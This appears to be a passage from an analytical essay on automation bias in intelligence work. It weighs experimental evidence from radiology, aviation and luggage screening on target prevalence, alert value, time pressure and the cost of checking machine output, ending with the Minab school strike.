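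The other, more serious problem is that no radiologist in these experiments faced an enemy who was trying to deceive the software. The formula can't be used without an estimate of the effect among people who did, and the experiments included no such people to give more weight to.

*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) examines differences between whole settings rather than between the individuals within them. It uses experiments with small loans in six countries to predict the effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but its model has nine terms for features of the lending environment, such as interest rates and loan sizes. At least four combinations of those terms therefore remain undetermined, however many borrowers each experiment includes. Medicine and aviation, counted as two settings,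 allow only one comparison, while intelligence work may differ from both in the rarity of targets, time pressure, feedback, layers of review and the presence of an enemy. This count slightly understates what can be learned, because experimenters can vary some of these conditions, such as time pressure, within a single laboratory.

Researchers can still calculate a range under stated assumptions, as in this invented case adapted from a numerical example by Boyarsky and colleagues. At one site, where people have ample time and good feedback, a failing aid adds 30 percentage points to their error rate. At another, where they are rushed and get poor feedback, it adds 42. The two studies show that haste and poor feedback together add 12 points, but not how much each adds. If neither can change the effect by more than 10 points, haste must add between 2 and 10. At a third site, where people are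 rushed but get good feedback, the effect is therefore between 32 and 40 points.

Suppose the third site also has an enemy. The effect could be larger if the enemy exploits the aid's weaknesses, or smaller if people who expect deception check more carefully. With the same limit of 10 points, the range widens to between 22 and 50 points, so the effect is still positive but its size is uncertain. With a limit of 25 points on each condition, the range runs from −8 to 80, so even the direction is uncertain. The range depends heavily on the limit, which is assumed rather than measured.

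If a condition does not change the effect, it needs no adjustment. If it does, the right treatment depends on where the condition varied. If it varied among people within the experiments, reweighting the results can work. If it varied only between experiments, analysts can at best estimate a range for the effect. If it was absent from all the experiments, they need a new experiment or a guess that is openly labeled as one.

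### The argument from shared psychology

People often skip these adjustments because they think automation bias comes from limited attention and a wish to save effort, which work the same way in everyone. They therefore expect analysts who use fallible aids to show the bias too. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) relied on a similar assumption in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, when they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or machine adviser. They used the general public to study a military task because they saw no reason to think that the people who normally do it would behave differently.

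The premise about attention has good support. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and bias. But it also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention, as in the simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Limited attention therefore leads to complacency only under certain conditions, and finding out whether analysts work under them requires looking at their jobs.

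The premise that everyone is alike in this respect also has some support. According to the same review, automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. That is strong evidence that analysts are not immune. However, training can still reduce the bias. Skitka's lesson about errors cut the number of wrong instructions that students followed by about a third.

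Evidence that analysts will show automation bias does not establish that they will show it as often as pilots did, because incentives, training and the structure of the task all affect how often it appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the bias's size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reports that time pressure may matter in some tasks and not in others.

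The best evidence on incentives comes from the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI systems that explain their advice. Nine of its studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on tasks unlike their own work. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

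Studies that find little or no automation bias among experts should only partly reassure intelligence agencies, because experts are harder to recruit than crowd workers and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Dratsch and colleagues found a very large effect among radiologists doing a familiar task, although no patient's care depended on it. The survey also links bias to forecasting tasks, which are harder and involve incomplete data. Analysts' expertise and stake in their work should make the bias rarer, but the forecasting they do should make it more common.

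An agency also cannot assume that announcing the right incentives will create them. Dratsch told the RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study, that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. But in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later tested whether civilians can stand in for soldiers. They gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers after receiving advice only a little more than half as often as the civilians, so age and education did not capture every relevant difference between the groups. The cadets had less need of advice,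 since they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

This comparison shows that matching people on age and education was not enough to predict how they would respond to an adviser. It does not by itself show that the cadets were less biased, because changing an answer is not necessarily an error. Before seeing the results, the researchers gave reasons to expect either outcome. Officers might defer more because combat rewards speed, or less because their training covers the limits of the technology. The cadets and the civilians had the same human limits on attention, so those limits could not have been used to predict which group would defer more.

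## Rare targets and rare machine errors

Experiments on automation bias usually contain far more targets and far more machine errors than real work does. Researchers have little choice, because a volunteer who judged 50 images at realistic rates would probably see no target. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports that the target appears in half or all of the trials in a standard laboratory search, whereas fewer than 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the 40 machine suggestions were wrong.

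Raising the prevalence of targets changes how likely an alert is to be correct and how readily people report what they see, while a higher aid error rate affects how far people trust the aid and how often that trust does harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that an aid fails on 30% of cases in an experiment and each failure raises a person's chance of error by 25 percentage points. That makes 75 extra errors per 1,000 cases. An aid in real use might fail on only 1% of cases. Even if people trusted it so much that each failure raised their chance of error by 60 points, there would be only 6 extra errors per 1,000. An experiment with frequent failures can therefore understate the effect of each failure and still overstate the total harm.

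Rare machine errors do not necessarily make people trust the machine too much. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) concludes from earlier research that people depend more on an aid when it is more reliable, but that the increase is smaller than the extra reliability warrants.

### What an alert is worth

The positive predictive value of an aid follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the aid's accuracy with the prevalence of the target, p. The aid makes a correct flag when a case is a target and the aid detects it, which has probability sensitivity × p. It raises a false alarm when a case is not a target and the aid flags it anyway, which has probability (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives the positive predictive value:

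PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this to 100,000 cases and an aid with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A prevalence of 50% is typical of laboratory studies, and 0.6% is close to the rate at which AI-supported screening found cancer in the Swedish trial.

| Prevalence | Targets flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Chance that an unflagged case is a target | Aid error rate |
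|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6% | 540 | 4,970 | 9.8% | 0.06% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

An alert from this aid multiplies the odds of a target by 18, its 90% hit rate divided by its 5% false-alarm rate. Even odds become 18 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99,999 become about 1 to 5,556. In the second case, the alert is almost certainly false even though it makes a target much more likely.

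The aid error rate is the same to one decimal place in the last two rows, although the positive predictive value falls by a factor of more than 500. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a broken detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of only 0.001%. At that prevalence, the working detector would need a specificity of about 99.9991% for half of its alarms to be real.

Designers often accept more false alarms than they need to. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) explains that they set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and that most of the resulting alarms are false.

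### Responding to alerts and to silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting as if there is a target when the system issues an alert, and reliance means acting as if there is none when it issues no alert. Misplaced compliance leads to commission errors, and misplaced reliance leads to omission errors.

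An ideal user would base compliance on the chance that an alert is correct (the positive predictive value) and reliance on the chance that an unflagged case is clear. When targets are rare, most alerts are false and nearly all unflagged cases are clear. An analyst who doubts every alert and relaxes whenever there is none may therefore be responding sensibly in both situations.

Real users do not keep the two judgments separate. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, as if screening luggage. A red cue before a grid indicated a threat, and a green cue indicated none. The researchers measured how much each cue changed the students' readiness to report a 3, compared with trials that had no cue.

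Making the green cue less accurate did not affect the students' compliance with the red one. But when false alarms reduced the red cue's accuracy to 75%, the students stopped relying on the green cue, even though it was right 90% of the time. They also did worse than if they had simply copied the cues.

If analysts behave the same way, frequent false alarms might protect them from omission errors, because they would keep searching the images that the software had cleared. But that is a long extrapolation, because the 3 appeared on half of the trials, the students learned after each trial whether they had been right, and 75% is far above the positive predictive value that an aid is likely to have when targets are rare.

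Doctors often override alerts when most of them are of little use, as with hospital prescribing software, which warns about allergies, unsuitable doses and drug interactions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital had overridden 92% of 7,098 alerts. It also noted that override rates had stayed high for 20 years.

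A high override rate does not prove algorithm aversion, because many alerts should be overridden. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share depended on the type of alert, and overrides of allergy warnings were justified more consistently than overrides of drug interaction warnings.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. Only 28 of the alerts (7%) were relevant to the patient. Doctors acted on 13 of those 28 (46%) and on no more than 14 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (4%). They were evidently telling the two apart, though they still overrode 15 relevant alerts. These percentages may not hold for the whole system, because the researchers sampled from alerts that doctors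 often overrode and the reviewers agreed only moderately about which were relevant.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that doctors who see too many false alerts may override them from habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm. An analyst with a queue of flagged images faces similar odds. At a positive predictive value of 7%, an analyst who dismissed every flag would be right 93% of the time but would make the software useless.

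A low positive predictive value does not always make people sceptical. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), 304 of the 420 lesions that an AI marked on mammograms were false positives. The second radiologist to read the images corrected 29 of 46 such errors when the AI had marked large harmless calcium deposits, but only 9 of 42 when it had marked harmless masses. People may dismiss false alarms much more easily when they can see why the machine is wrong than when the flagged object looks like a target.

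### How rarity changes what people report

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a machine's help. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated baggage. Their miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016).

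The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months so that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where prevalence was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

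The session differed from the clinic in prevalence, but the radiologists also knew during the session that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made the radiologists less careful, but the opposite happened. Running the session at realistic prevalence would have required thousands of normal mammograms.

Rarity mainly affects how much evidence people require before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other things did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true rise is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report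 the largest effects. Few of the studies used a prevalence below 1%, so applying their results to the rarest intelligence targets means extrapolating.

A stricter threshold can be reasonable. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues wrongly reported cancer in 20% of healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. If the measured rates are accurate, then among 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, the clinic's threshold would miss 3 cancers and recall 198 healthy women, while the session's would miss 1.2 cancers and recall 267. The session's threshold would therefore lead to almost 40 more unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and an agency looking for missile launchers might judge this differently from a hospital.

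The effect could go in either direction for analysts. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the threshold rose more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and analysts seldom get such feedback. In other experiments, people sorted items along a continuous scale, such as from harmless to threatening, without feedback. When threatening items became rarer, people began to count milder ones as threatening. During a quiet year, an analyst who grades the hostility of intercepted messages might therefore lower the threshold for calling one hostile, while a colleague who searches images for launchers might raise the threshold for reporting one.

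### Rare targets with an aid

The prevalence effect and automation bias may reinforce each other. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) used an artificial task modelled on breast screening. People were more likely to miss a target that the software had failed to mark, especially when targets were rare. This effect did not appear with an interactive aid, possibly because people do not use such aids much. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, few participants called up the aid when it was optional. Participants missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms, when the aid's marks appeared only after they had searched the image themselves.

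In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested whether the wording of an aid's advice makes a difference. In four experiments, 152 people without medical expertise each judged 300 mammograms, and the researchers had edited a tumour into 30 of them. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 images with a tumour and 90 of the 270 without, so its positive predictive value was 18%. In two experiments, it showed a message only when it suspected cancer. In the other two, it commented on every image and labelled those it cleared either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

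Across the experiments, participants missed more tumours when the aid had not flagged them. No group worked without the aid, so this comparison, like the one by Dratsch and colleagues, cannot separate the benefit of correct flags from any harm caused by missing ones. Comparing the two kinds of aid gives better evidence. Participants missed more tumours overall when the software gave a result for every image than when it flagged only suspicious ones, although both versions were equally accurate. An explicit all-clear seems to discourage searching more than the absence of a flag does.

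This suggests that leaving cleared images unlabelled would be an easy precaution for imagery analysts. But 10% prevalence is still far higher than most intelligence targets would have, and an aid that is wrong on a third of all images is a poor one. The two kinds of aid also went to different groups of people.

### Test images hidden in the work

If people miss targets because they seldom see any, an organisation can show them more. Airports in many countries do this with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied whether such tests also help people find real targets.

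In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among L-shapes, and the T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 test displays that contained a T raised the share of Ts that the students found in the ordinary displays, without raising false alarms. In a later experiment, the students looked for both a T and an O. When every test display contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the tested letter.

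An agency could use the same method by inserting old images of launchers into an analyst's queue. On this evidence, the tests would help analysts find launchers like the ones in the test images, but not a new model or one disguised as a lorry. The tests would also have to be frequent. If real launchers appear in 1 of 100,000 images, the agency would have to add about 11,000 test images to every 100,000 ordinary ones to raise the apparent prevalence to 10%, and analysts would spend about a tenth of their time on test images.

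Inserting tests is not clearly better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted tests did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues report that airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than those that did not. But governments keep screeners' results secret, so outsiders cannot check how much the system contributes.

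Inserted images can also show an organisation how many targets its staff miss, even if they don't improve anyone's performance. The organisation could otherwise learn this only from disasters or later discoveries. Evans and colleagues used their 100 mammograms to measure misses. As a safeguard, they told any radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on one of these cases that it was a test. An intelligence agency would need a similar safeguard to stop a report of an invented missile site from reaching a minister.

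### A study in which half the women had cancer

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows that results from an artificial case mix can be misleading. The study used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read the images in the usual Swedish way, with two readings and a discussion of anything suspicious. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI's scores and marks. The researchers compared both rounds with the decisions other radiologists had made when the women were screened.

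The last column of the table shows what the positive predictive value would be if radiologists kept the same sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 0.6%.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value in the study | Positive predictive value at 0.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 97% | 19% |
| Study without AI | 81% | 67% | 71% | 1.5% |
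| Study with AI | 75% | 86% | 84% | 3% |

Without AI, the study radiologists found many more of the cancers than the original radiologists had, but they also wanted to recall a third of the healthy women, a pattern that fits the prevalence effect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and lowered their threshold for recall without meaning to.

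But the study does not isolate the effect of prevalence. The original radiologists were different people, and unlike the study radiologists, they could consult biopsy histories, reported symptoms and earlier images. Earlier images let a radiologist dismiss a shadow that has not changed in four years. Without them, the radiologist may have to call it suspicious, which could explain some of the fall in specificity. The study radiologists also knew that a false alarm would not frighten a real patient or fill up a clinic. Each of these differences could shift the results in the same direction as high prevalence, and the study provides no way to separate their effects.

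The comparison between the two rounds with and without AI is cleaner, since the radiologists, images and prevalence were the same. The AI on its own would have flagged 69% of the cancers and left 96% of the healthy women unflagged, and the radiologists' results moved towards the AI's on both measures. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also wrongly recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124, so their total mistakes fell from 196 to 148. However, the AI round always came second, so practice may have contributed to these changes.

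Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this influence, in which people adopt the machine's threshold, from a general rise in mistakes caused by trusting wrong advice. Adopting the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and may be an improvement. Counting only the 39 lost cancers would make it look like automation bias, and counting only the false alarms would make it look like a success, so an experiment on analysts should report both kinds of error. An agency should choose its software's threshold knowing that its analysts will probably move towards it.

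### Prevalence in intelligence work

Experiments on military tasks can also inflate the rates of targets and machine errors. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people from a university searched sonar images of the seabed for naval mines, a task that resembles searching satellite images for hidden equipment. Half of the images contained mines, and the software was wrong on 17% of all images. On its cautious setting, the software flagged 39 of 50 mines and 6 of 50 images without one. On its more sensitive setting, it flagged 45 mines and raised 12 false alarms.

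The positive predictive value was therefore 87% on the first setting and 79% on the second. If mines appeared in only 1% of images, those values would fall to 6% and 4%. Participants who had not been told about the settings reported mines more readily when the software did, which fits the drift that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw. But most of the alerts were right, so the experiment cannot show how participants would treat alerts that were wrong more than nine times in ten. The software also did not improve their accuracy, which was 84% without it once they had practised and 81% or 82% with it.

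Targets are rarest in attack warning. A missile-launch detector is silent almost all the time, and its silence is almost always correct, but the same would be true if it were broken. Ten years without an alarm may make the crew confident in the detector, but they are almost no evidence that it would detect a launch. When an alarm does sound, it is probably false, but a crew that dismissed every alarm for that reason would eventually dismiss a real attack. The hospital studies are a better guide to the risk of dismissing a real alarm than the mammography experiments with planted errors, because most of the alerts doctors see are also unhelpful.

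In a wartime queue of suspected targets, prevalence can be high. Suppose that 80% of the people or vehicles that reach the software really are military targets. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the software's positive predictive value is 98.6%, so only about one flagged case in 73 is a mistake. The analyst who approves the list has to catch a rare non-target, about as uncommon as the cancers in the clinic that Evans and colleagues studied. The prevalence effect suggests that the analyst will often miss it, which here means an attack on a civilian. This is an extrapolation, since in most experiments the targets were rare, not the non-targets. But it implies that analysts should worry most about omission errors when they search for rare targets, and about commission errors when they approve likely ones.

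Software also changes the prevalence of targets in the images that analysts review. If it sorts a million images, 6,000 of which contain a target, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before, it flags 55,100 images, and nearly 10% of them contain a target. Only 600 of the 944,900 unflagged images, about one in 1,575, contain one. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to lower their threshold for a list that software has marked as high-risk and to raise it for a low-risk list. An analyst who spot-checks the unflagged images would then be looking for very rare targets with an unusually strict threshold, and would probably overlook the targets that the software had missed.

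Agencies often do not know the prevalence of targets, and an enemy who decides when targets appear can change it. The number of flags is a poor guide to prevalence. Software that flags 5.51% of images implies a prevalence of 0.6% if its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. If its specificity is instead 94.5%, the same number of flags implies a prevalence of about 0.012%, and the positive predictive value falls from 9.8% to 0.2%. To tell the two situations apart, analysts would have to examine a random sample of images without the software's help. They would find a target in about one image in 167 in the first situation and about one in 8,450 in the second.

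## Time pressure and the cost of checking

Examining images without the software takes time, and so does any other check on a machine's output. An analyst with a queue to clear has to take that time from something else. It is worth checking an item when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the aid is wrong about the item, d is the probability that a check would reveal the mistake, L is the loss if nobody notices the mistake, and c is what the person gives up to make the check, including whatever else they could have done with the time. If a check always reveals the mistake, d is 1, and the rule is that the expected loss from an unnoticed error must exceed c.

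Under a tight deadline, every minute spent checking one item is taken from another. Rushed checks may also find fewer errors. Both are reasons to check less, even for an analyst who trusts the machine no more than before. A hurried analyst who checks less is therefore not necessarily complacent, because how much checking is warranted depends on the time available as well as the aid's reliability.

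People can misjudge every quantity in the inequality. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot they felt more confident and reported less mental effort, even in cases where a right answer became a wrong one. Someone who feels surer will underestimate p and see less reason to check. L is also easy to underrate when it falls on someone other than the analyst who spends time checking, such as a stranger wrongly named on a target list.

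Suppose an analyst has 240 items to review in a 480-minute shift, or two minutes each. The aid is wrong on 5% of them, or 12 items. A full check takes 12 minutes and always finds the error if there is one. Checking every item would take six shifts, so an analyst who spent one whole shift checking would cover 40 items and find about 2 of the 12 errors.

With these figures, a check is worth making if an unnoticed error would be worse than losing 240 minutes of work (12 ÷ 0.05). Many intelligence errors would be far worse than losing half a shift, so by this measure the analyst should check all 240 items, which one person cannot do. Telling the analyst to be more careful doesn't help, so the agency has to put more people on the queue, shorten it, or accept about ten errors a shift.

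Halving the time for a check would let the analyst find 4 errors and leave 8, but halving the aid's error rate would help more. There would be only 6 errors to begin with, and the analyst would find one and leave 5. The analyst could do slightly better still by choosing what to check. If the 40 most doubtful items had an error rate of 20%, checking them would find 8 errors and leave 4. But that works only if the aid's mistakes look doubtful, and some of the worst ones may not.

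### Experiments with a time limit

If time pressure makes it harder to check a machine's output, we would expect hurried people to follow machines more often and accept more of their mistakes. The evidence is mixed but fairly good for the first prediction and weak for the second.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people search X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people looked at the bag, and the shorter limit made them less accurate with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after they had looked, and the shorter limit made only the people without an aid less accurate. This fits the earlier evidence that people use advice better once they have formed their own view, although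 the order varied only between the two experiments.

People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so deferring to it more often could have raised their scores. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. If time pressure did make people defer more, the increase was too small, or came too often in the wrong cases, to help them.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimates, and in each round half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Wrong advice overturned a correct answer in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it, or 7% in both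 cases. (Those 280 include images where the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake, so 7% is not the share of wrong advice that the experts followed.)

These 19 mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the true percentage, compared with 19.4 without it. The paper concludes that time pressure seems to make automation bias more severe but no more frequent. However, the mistakes varied so much in size that an 8-point gap between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance.

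The evidence is firmer that the experts relied on the AI more when hurried. In a statistical model of their final answers, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance rose significantly. The change was small. It would move the final answer by about one and a half percentage points if an expert's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%. Relying more on the AI may not have been a mistake, since the paper cites research suggesting that people should usually give good independent advice about half the weight. With the AI and the countdown, the experts' average error was 12.2 points, lower than the 13.6 points with neither.

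*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment with a task closer to security work. The researchers showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. They switched their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for 2 seconds and on 14.8% of those they had seen for 10 seconds.

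Switching more often does not prove that they trusted the system more. Their first answers were worse when they had less time, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more occasions to switch. They also did not accept significantly more of its mistakes. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% relative to their first answers in the 2-second condition and by 31% in the 10-second condition. The researchers had predicted a difference in this direction, but the system made only two mistakes in each condition, too few to establish whether the difference was real. They had kept mistakes rare so that the system would resemble modern ones. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, had found no significant effects.

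When the system was wrong, participants who had said they were guessing switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 33% of pairs, compared with 7% for those who had said they were certain. Time pressure may therefore do some of its harm by leaving people without a firm opinion of their own to compare with the system's output.

In a 2009 experiment, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions and tightened the timing requirements towards the end. Under pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Using automation more often does not necessarily mean accepting its output without checking it.

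The luggage, pathology and face experiments all set a time limit for each item. Analysts more often face a backlog, and *Stuck on Suggestions* acknowledges that pathologists do too. Someone with a backlog can spend 12 minutes on a suspicious item and rush the next five, which a limit on each item prevents. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the faces had already vanished when the verdict appeared, so participants could compare it only with their memory. These experiments therefore give some evidence about how haste affects people's judgment, but very little about when they choose to check.

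### How hard the advice is to check

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed earlier studies and looked at how difficult it is to check a machine's advice, which they call verification complexity. Researchers had tended to think that automation bias occurs only when several tasks compete for attention, as complacency did in the simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically when people were making a diagnosis and the advice was hard to verify.

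The two findings are compatible if automation bias depends on total mental load. Watching a gauge is easy unless the person also has to steer, while checking a diagnosis is demanding on its own. Lyell and Coiera warn that the studies report bias in very different ways and that few tested it statistically against a control group.

One experiment counts against this explanation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), people prescribed medicines with software that sometimes missed errors or raised incorrect alerts. They made both omission and commission errors, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected the number of errors. The paper still concludes that people need to verify the software's advice, but acknowledges that attempts to get them to do so have had little success.

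Checks differ greatly between the three kinds of work. A pilot can read a second gauge in a few seconds. A radiologist already has the image in view, so a check means looking at it again and perhaps looking at an earlier scan. An analyst who doubts a machine summary may need the raw intercept, which another agency might hold under a clearance the analyst lacks. The intercept may also be in a language the analyst cannot read.

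By the inequality, if the aid is wrong 5% of the time, a three-second look at a gauge is worthwhile whenever an error would waste more than a minute. A 12-minute check is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than four hours. If the analyst can't read the original and can only compare a second machine translation, which might reveal one mistake in five, the threshold rises to 20 hours. If the analyst can't get the source at all, being more diligent doesn't help.

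Checking for omissions is usually harder than checking positive claims. Suppose a language model summarises ten reports. An analyst can check one sentence of the summary by opening the report it came from, but has to read all ten to check that the model left out nothing important, which uses up the time the summary was supposed to save. An agency that plans its staffing around that saving has in effect decided that analysts will rarely check for omissions.

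This suggests that analysts will leave more machine errors unchecked than pilots or radiologists do. Skitka's students often followed wrong instructions that a glance at the screen would have exposed, and people who skip a glance are probably no more willing to spend 12 minutes checking. But those students had nothing to lose. An analyst whose mistake could start a war has a much larger L, and may check despite the time it takes.

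### Fast and slow intelligence work

Some intelligence work, such as targeting and current reporting (which tells officials what has just happened), has deadlines of hours or minutes. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recounts a case that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake.

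Keating thinks this looks like a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but he notes that no outsider knows how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered. It isn't known how long the analyst had to check the claim or what other evidence was available.

A long-range estimate, such as a forecast of a country's navy in ten years' time, can take weeks or months. A 12-minute check adds almost nothing to that, so experiments with limits of 2 to 10 seconds are a poor guide to how analysts will behave when writing one. Even the 30-minute limit in a German experiment described below is closer to the pace of current reporting. If analysts working on an estimate fail to check a machine's claim, the likelier reasons are that they could not get at the source or did not think to doubt the claim.

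Even an analyst who has three months for an estimate may be rushed, though, because they may also have a queue to clear every morning. Edmondson fears that fast digital platforms erode deep understanding. He describes the pressure as structural and unintended, so a generous deadline would not necessarily remove it. He wants analysts to explicitly choose a "posture", so that they catch the problem before it causes large-scale failures.

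Slow and fast work also depend on each other. Analysts build databases over years, and other people use them in a hurry, so an old mistake can reach someone who has no time to look for it.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many commentators blamed AI, and the strike has become a common example of the dangers of relying on machines in war.

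News reports agree most clearly that the military used outdated data. The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) showed that the school had been fenced off from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites people briefed on a preliminary inquiry, who said US Central Command took its coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

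Keating reports that the school was one of 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the campaign, in a barrage that the Maven Smart System helped to coordinate. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, puts the total at 5,500 strikes in 11 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that a human always made the final decision.

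Checking the target would probably have saved the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people normally review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who compared new satellite photos with old ones could have seen the added walls and separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. If each check took half an hour, which is a guess, about 63 people could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. That is little work compared with the loss, though the full list of possible targets was presumably longer than the list of those struck.

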